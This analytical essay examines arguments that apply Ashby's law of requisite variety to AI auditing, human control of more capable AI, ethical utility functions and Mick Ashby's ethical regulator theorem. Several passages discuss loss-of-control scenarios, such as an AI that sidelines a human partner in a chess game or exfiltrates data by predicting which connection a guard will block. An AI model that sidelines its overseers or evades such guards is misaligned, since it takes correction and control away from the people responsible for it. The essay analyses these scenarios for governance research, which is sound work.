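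*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models periodic auditing as a game. An auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular deficient control is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.69 over three annual audits, provided the firm leaves it deficient throughout. The firm complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught. Over a single audit, a control that costs $100,000 is therefore worth maintaining if getting caught would cost more than $312,500. An annual audit can thus give the firm a reason to maintain the control every day, even if the audit's verdict contains only a few bits of information.

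The same source's numbers don't quite support its conclusion that the frequency of audits matters less than the detection rate within each one. If the auditor noticed every deficiency in the 8 controls, the yearly chance of detection would rise only to 0.40, while a second audit each year would raise it to 0.54. Checking all 20 controls, which automation might make affordable, would raise it to 0.80.

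Studies in other fields suggest that inspections change behaviour, though sometimes only a little. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs.

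A larger trial by the same researchers found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 hazardous American workplaces, some of which the federal safety agency chose by lottery for inspection. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, being chosen reduced serious injuries by an average of 3% over the year of the lottery and the next three, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). All the workplaces faced the lottery, so the trial could not measure how much the risk of inspection had made all of them more careful.

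*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) comes closer to measuring deterrence. Brazil audits randomly selected municipalities for their use of federal money, and a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. Using a model of how politicians respond to incentives, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to a greater perceived threat of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

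None of these studies involved AI agents, and deterrence acts on the firm, which then has to control the agents. Deterrence also requires auditors who can find out what the firm is doing. At the lower of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. A penalty also cannot supply knowledge that the firm lacks. If the firm's gate does not detect a new kind of leak, the leak will continue until somebody discovers it, even if the firm fears the next audit.

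## The claim that people cannot control an AI more capable than they are

Some writers use Ashby's law to argue that people cannot control an AI more capable than they are, even if auditors and agencies get more staff, better tools or wider powers. The law has no term for capability, so these arguments have to connect capability with variety, and that connection is usually their weakest part.

### A queen with nowhere to go

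The claim takes up one sentence of *The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk. Most of the post describes an imaginary chess game in which an AI plays White, and a human and a second AI play Black as a team. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die. The AI partner makes all the other moves and may use any piece. The die represents the difference in speed between people and machines. If the human tells the partner to put winning above everything else, the partner may arrange Black's pieces so that the queen can do little harm. The human can still make any legal queen move, but those moves have less and less effect on the game.

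In a list of related work, the post says that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems", but it gives no argument for this. A reader who had looked up the law asked for one. The reader could see how a regulator with few responses might fail to cope with many disturbances, and guessed that the author was treating people as the regulator, the AI as the source of disturbances, and greater capability as having more moves available. The reader then asked how the author related capability to variety.

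The author answered by describing a different situation, in which the world fills up with advanced AIs and their actions are disturbances that people have to correct. Ashby had written that a species survives by keeping disturbances away from its genes. The author suggested that people have something like cognitive genes to protect, and that their ability to protect them depends on the capacity of the channel through which they make corrections. Cody and colleagues quote Ashby's statement of this form of the law, that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety".

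The reply is a reasonable analogy, but it needs an acceptable set. A species does well if its genes stay nearly constant, whereas people want their beliefs to change when they learn something. A regulator that shielded people's beliefs from every disturbance would block good arguments along with manipulation. Someone would have to decide which changes count as harm before anyone could work out how much correction people need. The reply also no longer depends on the AIs being more capable than people, since a million crude spam programs are also a source of disturbance.

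Ashby's law applies to the chess game, but in a way that has little to do with capability. A queen in the middle of an empty board has 27 moves, so with the pass the human has 28 options, or 4.8 bits of variety. At the start of a game, its own side's pieces surround the queen, so the human can only pass and has zero bits. A partner who keeps the queen shut in therefore removes all of the human's variety, even if the partner is just clumsy and never gets round to moving the pawns in front of it.

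Whether the human has lost anything depends on what the human wants. If the human only wants to win, the human and the partner together are the regulator, White supplies the disturbances, and shutting in the queen may be good play. If the human also wants to take part, the partner's moves are among the disturbances. The same reader made a similar objection, that a partner who truly shared the human's goals would give up some chance of winning to let the human play. The reader added that shutting the human out completely would put Black at a serious disadvantage, since Black would in effect be playing without a queen.

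### More moves and better moves

Chess also shows that a player can be more capable without having more moves. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 possible replies, so each side has 4.3 bits of variety whatever the player's skill. A grandmaster will still beat a beginner with either colour, and may even use less variety. A grandmaster who opens with the king's pawn in half of all games and the queen's pawn in the other half uses 1 bit on the first move, while a beginner who picks at random uses all 4.3.

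A random number generator that produces 1,000 bits at a time is a more extreme case. It has about 10³⁰¹ possible outputs but no aims or skill, and it can still defeat a regulator. Suppose its output determines which of the 1,000 binary digits in a message are flipped, and an editor who sees the flips can send only 200 bits of corrections. Every pattern of flips needs its own correction, so k = 1 and at least 800 bits of uncertainty remain. The editor fails because of the generator's variety. The owner of a chess program that no human can beat, on the other hand, can stop it by closing its window.

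Ashby thought that intelligence was connected to his law. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Ashby's observation that intelligence tests all ask people to select the right answers from a larger set. The law limits this kind of selection, so a person's intelligence "cannot exceed his capacity as a transducer", a device that turns inputs into outputs.

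A system needs a certain amount of variety to be highly capable at a varied task, but it can have any amount of variety without being capable. If a test has 100 questions, each with four options that are equally likely to be right, the answer key contains 200 bits. A candidate who gets everything right must produce answers that carry all 200. A candidate who guesses at random also produces 200 bits of variety, but the guesses carry no information about the key, and the expected score is 25.

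Supervising the perfect candidate also doesn't necessarily require 200 bits. An invigilator who knows none of the answers can still keep the candidate from leaving the room with the question paper. Checking the answers would require far more information, but that is a different job with a different set of acceptable outcomes.

### An honest AI with too many questions

Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have made a better argument from the law. It assumes that the AI is on people's side, reports truthfully, notices every potential problem, and asks a group of people what to do whenever it is unsure. As the system grows, it asks more questions, but the people think no faster. They must therefore find a way to think through more questions in the same time or give up control.

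These researchers measure variety more carefully than most people who cite Ashby. They define the requisite variety of a set of disturbances as the size of the smallest set of responses that includes a suitable one for each disturbance. One response can serve for several disturbances, so the definition doesn't assume that k = 1. By this measure, the five disturbances in Ashby's second table have a requisite variety of two for a regulator that wants outcome a.

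With that definition, the law implies that people lose control if the required answers outnumber those they can give. The weak point is the assumption that the number of required answers will keep growing. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day and refers the uncertain ones, one in 10,000, to its supervisors. They receive 100 questions a day and can answer 200. If the system makes ten times as many decisions and the same share is uncertain, it will refer 1,000. But if answers that people have already given cover nine in ten of those, only 100 are new. Supervisors can keep up with any number of decisions if new kinds of question arise slowly enough, and the law doesn't determine how fast they will arise.

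The researchers' own scenarios suggest that people do not always have to choose between greater throughput and surrender. In one, the number of important decisions stays roughly constant while the system grows, which they think would be very lucky. In another, people convey a finite amount of information about what they want, and the AI needs no monitoring after that. The amount might be small if the AI's concepts resemble human ones, or it might be about as much as a full description of a human brain. A simpler option is for the AI to wait when it has not received an answer. People would then keep control, but the AI would be slower, and they might give up control anyway if a competitor's AI did not wait.

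Yampolskiy thinks that enhancing people would not work for long. He expects that if a human and an AI merged into one system and only the AI kept improving, the human part would become "nothing but a bottleneck" and eventually be removed from control. The human part could plausibly become a bottleneck, but the claim that it would be removed is a prediction about how people, companies or machines would act, and needs evidence about their motives.

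### Yampolskiy's appeal to the law

Yampolskiy argues that humanity cannot, with complete certainty, "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". The paper concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Its proof uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI violates whether it obeys or not. This proves that nothing can follow every possible order, whether or not it is more capable than people. Yampolskiy then surveys impossibility results from other fields as further evidence, starting with Ashby's work.

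In the passage on Ashby, Yampolskiy makes two inferences. The first relies on the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby (1970), under which a regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because "people can't model superintelligent systems, which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control".

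The good regulator theorem does not support the claim that people cannot control an AI more capable than they are. It describes the best and simplest regulator, so a regulator that is merely good enough can do without a model. In the proof, a "model" is only a rule that assigns a response to each state of the system, and it may assign the same response to many states. A thermostat's model of a house can consist of "too cold" and "warm enough". To control a superintelligence, people would need to recognise which states call for different responses, but they would not need to follow all its reasoning. That could still be beyond them, especially if the system hid its plans, but the theorem does not show that it would be.

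The second inference is closer to the law of requisite variety. It starts from the premise that the real world presents "nearly infinite possibilities", so a superintelligence would need enough variety to deal with them safely. Only a general intelligence that creates new knowledge could have that much variety, and people cannot limit what such a system produces without taking away the variety it needs. An AI with enough variety to be safe would therefore have too much for people to control.

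This dilemma assumes that an AI needs all of its variety. Suppose an AI has a million possible actions and faces 10,000 situations, each of which needs its own response. It needs at least 10,000 actions. People could forbid the other 990,000 without reducing its ability to handle those situations, provided that the actions they leave include the useful ones. The dilemma is real where the same actions are both useful and dangerous, as they can be in virology. How often this happens depends on the work the AI does. Applying the inference to AI in general relies on analogy.

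Yampolskiy also quotes a result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that fits the general form of the law better than it fits his conclusion. Each bit of information that a controller gathers allows it to reduce a system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without the information. Even with no information, a controller can sometimes reduce entropy a great deal. If someone drops a marble at one of eight equally likely places on the side of a bowl, the marble ends up at the bottom every time, so the bowl removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the marble's position without gathering any information.

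For threats to humanity's existence, Yampolskiy writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This demand for certainty changes what an appeal to the law can add, because the law concerns how many outcomes are possible, not how bad they are. Suppose a safety team reduces an AI's million possible effects to two, "normal operation" and "catastrophe". The variety falls from 19.9 bits to at most 1, but catastrophe is still possible. If one failure is enough to end everything, the argument depends on there being a catastrophic action that no response can prevent, however much variety there is elsewhere.

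### What greater capability can add

Capability can be relevant to the argument in two ways. A more capable system may find harmful actions its overseers never thought of, which increases the number of disturbances. It may also understand its situation better, so its choices carry more information about what the overseers are doing.

For the first, it helps to turn the law into a count of failures. If the acceptable set has |A| members, each response can deal with at most k × |A| disturbances, so the regulator fails against at least

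|D| − k × |A| × |R|

of them. Say overseers know 100 kinds of harmful action and have a separate remedy for each, with one acceptable outcome and k = 1. If the AI finds 20 more kinds, at least 20 will go uncorrected. If cutting off the AI's access to the network happens to stop 15 of the new ones, however, only five remain. An action can be new to the overseers and still fall to a response they already have.

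Greater capability may also reduce the number of disturbances. A poor driving system might hit cyclists, misread signs and stop on railway crossings, while a better one might do none of these. The first part of the argument therefore works only for systems whose new harmful actions outnumber or outweigh the mistakes they no longer make.

The second way concerns what information each side has, and when. Suppose an AI tries to send data out through one of two connections, and a guard can block only one at a time. Each side has two moves, or 1 bit of variety.

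| Who sees the other's choice first | How often the guard blocks the data |
|---|---|
| The guard | Always |
| Neither, and both choose at random | Half the time |
| The AI | Never |

The variety on each side is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the outcome is constant, which is a regulator's goal, but it stays at the AI's target value. The AI now plays the role of R, and the guard's choice is the disturbance. This gives a definite meaning to the idea of human and machine controlling each other, which *The Queen's Dilemma*'s author also raised in reply to the reader.

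An AI could reach that position by predicting better, without gaining any new moves. The guard can counter this with a response that does not depend on the AI's choice, such as closing both connections.

The argument needs two more premises to conclude that people would lose control. The AI's actions must threaten essential variables, such as people's health or their supply of food and water, and people must have no response that deals acceptably with many of those actions at once. Suppose an AI finds hundreds of unrelated flaws in the software of hospitals and water companies. Each flaw needs its own repair, so for repairs k is close to 1. Disconnecting the hospitals would deal with all their flaws together, but if they can't treat patients without the network, disconnection also pushes an essential variable outside its limits, so the outcome is still unacceptable.

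If all this holds, and the AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, the law implies that people will fail to keep those variables within limits. This is the best form of the argument, and it is serious. It depends on how many flaws there are, how quickly people can repair them and how well hospitals can work offline. An AI's capability affects the first, while the other two depend on preparations that people can make before it arrives. Dewhurst describes requisite variety as one strategy among others for designing a controller, and a hospital that can run on paper for a week uses a different one.

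### Losing control to less capable machines

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* starts from what people want to achieve and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, have requisite variety, and keep the goals of any subordinates or subsystems sufficiently aligned with the main goal. People can therefore lose control of something they care about even if no AI gains control of it.

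The paper's distinction between intrinsic variety (what a system can do) and effective variety (what it will do) belongs to the third requirement. Suppose a house needs 8 kilowatts of heat in a blizzard. A 5-kilowatt heater lacks the intrinsic variety to cope. A 10-kilowatt heater has it, but if the owner has capped the output at 6 kilowatts to save fuel, the effective variety is too low and the house gets cold anyway. (Strictly, the paper also counts how often a heater can measure the temperature as part of its intrinsic variety.)

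The distinction corrects one fault in the argument from capability by focusing on how a system senses and chooses, which is where the grandmaster differs from the beginner. But the paper also stretches "variety" to cover heating power, the length of a fire hose and a political party's advertising budget, none of which is variety in Ashby's theorem. A 5-kilowatt heater with 1,000 settings has more variety than a 10-kilowatt heater that is either on or off, but it still can't warm the house in a blizzard because it lacks influence. Calling this a lack of variety confuses variety with capability again, in a different way.

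The paper's best-known conclusion, that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, rests mostly on examples. In some, AI reduces what people or organisations can do. Liu and colleagues (2026) gave participants an AI assistant for fraction problems and then withdrew it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The payments company Klarna used an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took eleven minutes. Klarna cut back on hiring, service got worse in unusual cases, and the company started hiring again.

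Klarna's experience fits Ashby's law quite well. Routine queries resemble one another, so a few kinds of answer cover most of them, while unusual cases tend to need their own answers. The number of conversations the assistant handled was therefore weak evidence of whether it could replace the staff. Klarna noticed the problem and reversed course, so it kept control of the decision to use AI even though it lost control of service quality for a time.

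In other examples, AI adds to the disturbances. Fake evidence is easy to produce and hard for a court to check, and AI-generated papers have overwhelmed the people who screen research. One large archive responded by accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science only after peer review. This single rule covers thousands of submissions, so, as with the regulation of chatbots, the increase in disturbances did not require a similar increase in responses. However, the rule also keeps out good papers that nobody has reviewed yet.

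These cases support the paper's modest conclusion, because in each of them people or organisations did worse at something they were trying to do. They do not support the claim that a more capable AI must escape human control, since the machines involved were often less capable than the people they replaced or burdened. The paper mentions an extreme scenario in which AI introduces more variety than any human system can handle, but it does not count disturbances or responses to show when that would happen. It also leaves for further work the situations in which other agents react to what a regulator does, such as the case of the guard and the two connections. The paper therefore largely replaces the argument from capability and leaves its most worrying version unexamined.

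## The claim that an AI's ethics must be as varied as human morality

Aliman, of Utrecht University, and Kester, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, also apply Ashby's law to the values that designers give an AI. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), they argue that an AI's utility function must reflect the variety of human moral judgements. A utility function gives each option a number, and an AI that maximises it chooses the option with the highest number. Aliman and Kester want society to write these functions explicitly, drawing on findings from neuroscience and psychology, instead of having machines learn them.

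Aliman and Kester worry that a function that leaves something out can give a high score to a terrible result. One of their examples in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) is an AI with the goal "make all people flourish", which kills everyone so that nobody is left who fails to flourish. They think the mistake is to score only the final state and ignore how people alive today would judge the way the AI reached it.

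### The attacker and the missing parameters

Aliman and Kester treat the problem as one of security. An attacker knows what most people consider right and wrong, and looks for a case that the utility function gets wrong. If the function contains no information about feelings, for example, the attacker can construct a case in which the right answer depends on them. The function cannot change human morality, so Aliman and Kester conclude that designers can counter the attacker only by increasing the function's variety, which they do "by encoding more relevant knowledge".

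They take this knowledge from neuroscience and psychology. According to the neuroscience they cite, the brain constructs moral judgements from sensations inside the body, information from the senses and past experience, so all moral judgements involve some feeling. The psychological theory of dyadic morality adds that people condemn an act more strongly the more they perceive an agent intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. Perceptions of harm differ between cultures and change as people discuss them.

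A utility function should therefore take account of the agent, the action, the patient and the person judging. Aliman and Kester write the classical utilitarian function as U(s'), where s' is the state of the world after the action. They propose to replace it with

U_x(s, a, s').

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action, and x is the person judging. The agent and patient have no symbols, so the descriptions of the states have to include them. Aliman and Kester would also include the time t, giving U_x((s, a, s'), t), but for simplicity they leave it out and update the function regularly, much as democracies hold regular elections.

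Their fuller version calculates the score in two steps, which shows where feelings affect it. The first function, m_x, gives the mental state of the person judging, which depends on the event and on that person's bodily sensations, prior experience and perception of their surroundings. The second function, v_x, turns that mental state into a number, the utility.

### How well the argument fits Ashby's table

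We can put this argument into Ashby's table by making the attacker's cases the rows and the function's verdicts the columns. Suppose most people accept 400 of 1,000 cases and condemn the other 600.

| Case | Verdict "acceptable" | Verdict "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Most people accept it (400) | Match | Mismatch |
| Most people condemn it (600) | Mismatch | Match |

A single verdict can produce the same result in up to 600 cases, so k is 600 and the bound is 1,000 / (600 × 2) = 0.83, which rules nothing out. Two verdicts are enough if the function has the information to assign the right one to each case. Ranking the cases would take more verdicts, but the function would still need information to put them in the right order. The probability version of the law, which concerns information, is therefore closer to what Aliman and Kester mean than the slogan they quote about variety destroying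 variety.

Even then, Ashby's law applies only loosely. In his game, R's response helps produce the outcome, just as a fencer's parry changes the path of the sword. A utility function only classifies cases, and its score for a poisoning does not change how ill the guest becomes. The AI that uses the function does act, but it may have no acceptable action available, even if the function scores every option correctly.

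Aliman and Kester thus use the law as an analogy. They also use the good regulator theorem as an analogy when they infer from it that the utility function must be a model of human moral intuitions. The theorem concerns a model of the system being regulated, but the AI's job is to act well in the world, not to regulate people's intuitions.

### The same outcome by accident and by intent

One step in the argument is sound without any analogy. Suppose a host serves a dish containing peanuts, and a cousin with a peanut allergy ends up in hospital. In one version, the host didn't know about the allergy. In the other, the host knew and wanted to hurt the cousin. (*Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* reports that research on intent uses a case like this.) A function that depends only on the cousin's condition has to give both versions the same score, but people generally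 judge intentional wrongs more harshly. Participants in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* rated the severity of intentional wrongs at 4.8 on average, and accidental ones at 3.4.

The proof takes one line. Let φ(c) be the features of a case c that the function uses, so that U(c) = g(φ(c)) for some rule g. If two cases have the same features, φ(c₁) = φ(c₂), then

U(c₁) = g(φ(c₁)) = g(φ(c₂)) = U(c₂).

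If people judge the two cases differently, the function's output must differ from their judgment in at least one. An attacker who knows which feature is missing can produce such pairs at will, so Aliman and Kester are right that this is a weakness.

The proof does not depend on cybernetics. In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1986) argued that every principle of choice uses some kinds of information and ignores others, and that we can assess a principle by the information it ignores. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a related result about AI systems that learn from rewards. A Markov reward function ignores how the system reached its present state, and the paper shows that no such function can express certain tasks.

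The proof depends on which features the function uses, however many arguments it has. U(s') treats the accident and the poisoning alike only if the description of s' omits the host's intent. The philosopher Douglas Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that anything relevant under a plausible moral theory can be included in a ranking of outcomes, although *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* notes that others disagree. "The cousin is in hospital because the host poisoned them on purpose" would then be a separate outcome. U_x(s, a, s') also cannot distinguish the two cases if s includes where the peanuts were but not what the host knew. Designers who use the longer notation may be more likely to remember such facts, but they still have to choose which ones to include.

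### More parameters and better judgements

A function can distinguish two cases and still evaluate them badly, for example by assigning more blame to accidents than to deliberate poisonings. Giving intent one fixed weight would not be enough either. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* reports that innocent intentions excuse harm more than they excuse violations of purity, such as incest.

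Extra parameters also give an attacker more to falsify. If the utility function takes intent into account, a poisoner can plant evidence of an accident. Aliman and Kester accept that an attacker might fool the AI's perception even if its utility function had enough variety.

Kester later helped fit a function of this kind to data. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues asked 89 people, mostly Dutch university students, what an automated vehicle should do in a series of dilemmas. The dilemmas varied in six attributes, including physical harm, legality and the victim's responsibility for the danger. The researchers began with 23 parameters for dilemmas involving serious harm and 25 for the rest, then cut each model to about 14, mainly because many parameters were strongly correlated. They warn that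 a more complex model might overfit, matching the quirks of a small sample instead of a general pattern.

The simplified models correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between two actions, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors are unavoidable because people disagree. If 60 of 100 people want the vehicle to swerve and 40 want it to brake, a function whose inputs don't include who is choosing can match at most 60 of the choices. The one-line proof applies again, with the person's identity as the missing feature x. Including x would solve the prediction problem, but the vehicle would still have to either swerve or brake.

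### Disagreement as a disturbance

Agreement among the participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Gros and colleagues attribute this to legitimate differences in values and say they want to make disagreement visible, not resolve it.

Aliman and Kester use people's judgements to decide which verdicts are correct, so those judgements help to define the acceptable set. The disturbances are the attacker's cases. This is better than treating moral variety as a disturbance, because someone who disagrees with the majority about a case is not attacking the system.

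Aliman and Kester nevertheless suggest that, besides increasing the function's variety, designers could try to reduce the variety of human moral judgements. They imagine a society in which everyone has a high level of well-being, where people's experiences and surroundings would become more alike and their moral judgements might converge. The prediction may be right, and improving people's lives is a benign way to bring about agreement. But agreement, which propaganda could produce just as well, would make an AI match people's judgements more often without improving its values.

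People disagree about how much intent matters. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes an experiment in ten societies that included a story about a man who put insecticide in a water source. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused him if he reasonably believed it was safe, while people in some other societies considered him nearly or exactly as bad as if he had known it was unsafe. Barrett and Saxe stress that the importance of intent also varies with the situation within each society. A function with a parameter for intent could represent any of these views, but it would not determine which one an AI should act on.

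### Features to ignore on purpose

People sometimes want a decision-maker to be unable to tell two cases apart. Examiners often mark scripts without seeing the candidates' names, and strict liability holds people responsible for harm they neither intended nor foresaw. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes such principles as making certain information "inadmissible".

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) applied such a principle to vehicles. Its rules prohibit any distinction between people based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. Commission member Christoph Lütge gave human dignity as the reason in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The commission also doubted that anyone could program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way, because such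 choices depend too much on the situation.

The participants in the Dutch experiment did take age into account. In dilemmas involving serious harm, they were more reluctant to hurt children and younger adults than people over 80, although weighing age made some of them uncomfortable. A function that copied their choices would break the German rule. A function without information about age would treat any two cases that differ only in age alike, so here the one-line proof works as a guarantee. (In real traffic, the designers would also have to watch for features that reveal age indirectly, such as walking speed.)

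### Adding up and checking the judgements

Aliman and Kester have partial answers to these problems. They recognise that people could not rate every possible event, so they propose an approximation. A society would first agree on a measure of success, such as satisfaction with its AI systems, and on a list of measurable parameters that may count. Each person would then choose parameters from the list, decide how each should affect the score, and distribute weights that add up to 1. With N people and j clusters of related parameters, the function for the whole society is

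U_Total(s, a, s') = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ).

Cᵢ is a cluster of parameters, fᵢⁿ is the function that person n uses to score it, and wᵢⁿ is the weight that person gives it. People can have different preferences as long as they agree on which parameters to list, how to add up the scores and how to measure success. A society could leave age off the list, and Aliman and Kester also allow legal rules to constrain the function.

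Aliman and Kester include the person judging in the utility function, but adding up the scores discards information about who judged what and so hides disagreement. Suppose 100 people rate two options from 0 to 10. Everyone gives the first option 5, while half give the second 10 and the other half give it 0. Both options total 500, so the total is the same whether people are generally indifferent or bitterly divided.

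Some moral conflicts also cannot be captured by any function that gives each option a single number. If people's principles rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, no set of numbers can match all three rankings, however many parameters the function has. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes such cycles in population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Eckersley suggests letting an AI treat some options as incomparable, so that it might ask a person, look for a better option or do nothing. Aliman and Kester hold that the impossibility theorems do not apply to functions that depend on the mental state of the person judging. Such functions can rank the same populations differently for different people or starting points, but for one person at one time they still give each population a single number,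 so the rankings cannot form a cycle.

Aliman and Kester propose validation checks before and after deployment. After deployment, society would compare the AI's results with the agreed measure of success. This safeguard is valuable because it could expose a function that has many parameters but works badly. Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, likewise recommends repeated revision in response to evidence and changing values.

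Before deployment, people would experience simulated events through films, audio stories or virtual reality while researchers measured how pleasant their feelings were from moment to moment. Pleasantness is a doubtful guide to ethics, since people may enjoy watching a charming fraud but find a life-saving amputation horrible to watch. Reactions also depend on the medium. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared 3D animations of traffic dilemmas with schematic 2D drawings. Participants gave more weight to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car, when they saw the animations. Designers would need a reason to trust one format more than the other before using either set of reactions to correct a utility function.

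## The ethical regulator theorem

Aliman and Kester want to make an AI ethical through the function that scores its options, whereas Mick Ashby, Ross Ashby's grandson, relies on rules. The "ethical regulator theorem" in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (Mick Ashby, 2020) is his claim that nine requirements are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical, whether it is a person, a machine, a company or a government.

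Two of the nine requisites come from existing theorems. One is the law of requisite variety, and the other is the good regulator theorem, under which the simplest of the most successful regulators must be models of the systems they regulate. Mick Ashby found the other seven by thinking about systems such as cash machines, juries and voting machines, and how someone might subvert them.

| Requirement | What the regulator needs | Necessary for effectiveness alone? |
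|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goals in a clear order of priority | Yes |
| Truth | Reliable information about the past and present | Yes |
| Variety | A wide enough range of possible actions | Yes |
| Predictability | A way to predict the effects of its actions | Yes |
| Intelligence | The ability to choose the best action | Yes |
| Influence | Pathways from the chosen action to the system | Yes |
| Ethics | Rules in a clear order of priority | No |
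| Integrity | Protection against tampering and rule-breaking | No |
| Transparency | Records that can later prove it acted ethically | No |

Mick Ashby uses "ethical" to mean obedient to the laws and rules of a particular society. Lawmakers settle the dilemmas in advance. If they decide that a runaway train should take the track with fewer people on it, the machine only has to follow the rule. He accepts that such a machine might obey evil laws, like those of Nazi Germany, and leaves that problem to politics. This definition fits Ross Ashby's theorem, where the set of acceptable outcomes also comes from outside the regulator, but "law-abiding regulator theorem" would be a more accurate name.

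### Variety, intelligence and influence

The most useful part of the paper is its criticism of people who use variety to explain too much. Mick Ashby writes that the power of his grandfather's law "has often been overstated", for example in the claim that the part of a system with the most variety will control it. In *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises* (Mick Ashby, 2018), he complains that practitioners tend to diagnose a "lack of variety" whenever a regulator fails.

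One of Mick Ashby's counterexamples is an election in which the candidate with more statements and strategies may lose to one who can buy more advertising. A hundred different speeches that each reach 50 people will probably win fewer votes than one slogan that reaches a million. His other counterexample is a robber with a gun. Using the gun is only one of the robber's possible actions, but it makes him much more effective. Ashby attributes both advantages to influence, which depends on the connections between the regulator and the system. He defines intelligence separately, as the ability to make an informed selection.

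Ross Ashby's table does include influence, although counting the responses doesn't reveal it. If a ship's rudder is stuck, every column of the table is the same, so the number of columns makes no difference. The law's general form also covers the gun. Suppose a robber meets ten kinds of victim, and each of his tricks works on only one kind, but a gun works on nine. The gun is then a response with a repeat number of nine, so the law can account for its effect without a separate requirement for influence.

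Mick Ashby also rejects the idea that money or weapons amplify variety, since an amplifier without noise cannot put out more variety than it takes in. Ross Ashby similarly wrote in his book that the law rules out direct amplification, but that a regulator can still supplement its variety from another source. This is a problem for the gain in the CASE framework, because supervisors' tools may add responses or let one response cover more cases, but they do not multiply the variety the supervisors already have.

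More variety isn't always better. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster proposed the ethical principle that people should always act to increase the number of choices. Mick Ashby replies that adding more and more kinds of propulsion to a spacecraft would make it heavier, more expensive and more likely to fail.

Mick Ashby states the law too strongly. He requires the range of actions to be "as rich as the range of potential disturbances or situations", which is true only if every disturbance needs its own response. Girolami and colleagues note that the variety a regulator needs also depends on the system's possible final states. Mick Ashby's own design contains a counterexample, a "fail-safe mode" that is a single response to many different violations.

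He stretches the good regulator theorem in a similar way. His predictability requirement calls for models accurate enough to rank the available actions, and he describes this as "nothing other than the good regulator theorem", but that theorem does not require a regulator to rank its actions. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader theorem, under which an observer can interpret any successful regulator in the paper's framework as having beliefs about its environment, though the model may be trivial. This theorem does not require ranking either.

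### A proof by thumb

Mick Ashby offers a proof that each requirement is necessary, which takes a few minutes. Readers look at a diagram of the regulator, cover each requirement in turn with a thumb, and ask whether what remains could still be effective or ethical. He calls the answers "rather obvious". This is a thought experiment that tests readers' intuitions. Ashby states no axioms and derives nothing from the two theorems he builds on.

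Truth, predictability and intelligence do not seem necessary for a regulator to be effective. A tortoise's shell protects it from most blows without sensing, predicting or choosing anything. A defender could reply that evolution did the choosing, and Mick Ashby's follow-up paper, *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Cybernetics Paradigm* (2022), allows a designer to build the intelligence into a regulator. On that reading, though, anything that works counts as intelligent, so the claim that regulators need intelligence has very little content.

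The transparency requirement has a different problem, which is that transparency is necessary by definition. Mick Ashby makes proof of ethical conduct part of being "truly ethical", because he thinks that a demand for trust enables betrayal. That is a good reason to require records from a company or a machine. But someone who finds a wallet in an empty street and returns it anonymously has acted ethically, even though they may never be able to prove it.

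He concedes that it is impossible to prove the nine requirements sufficient. He reports that no system he has considered depends on anything else, and he promises to add any requirement that readers find missing. The theorem is therefore a checklist, since he will extend it after every counterexample. Later in the paper he adds "a tenth requisite, empathic love".

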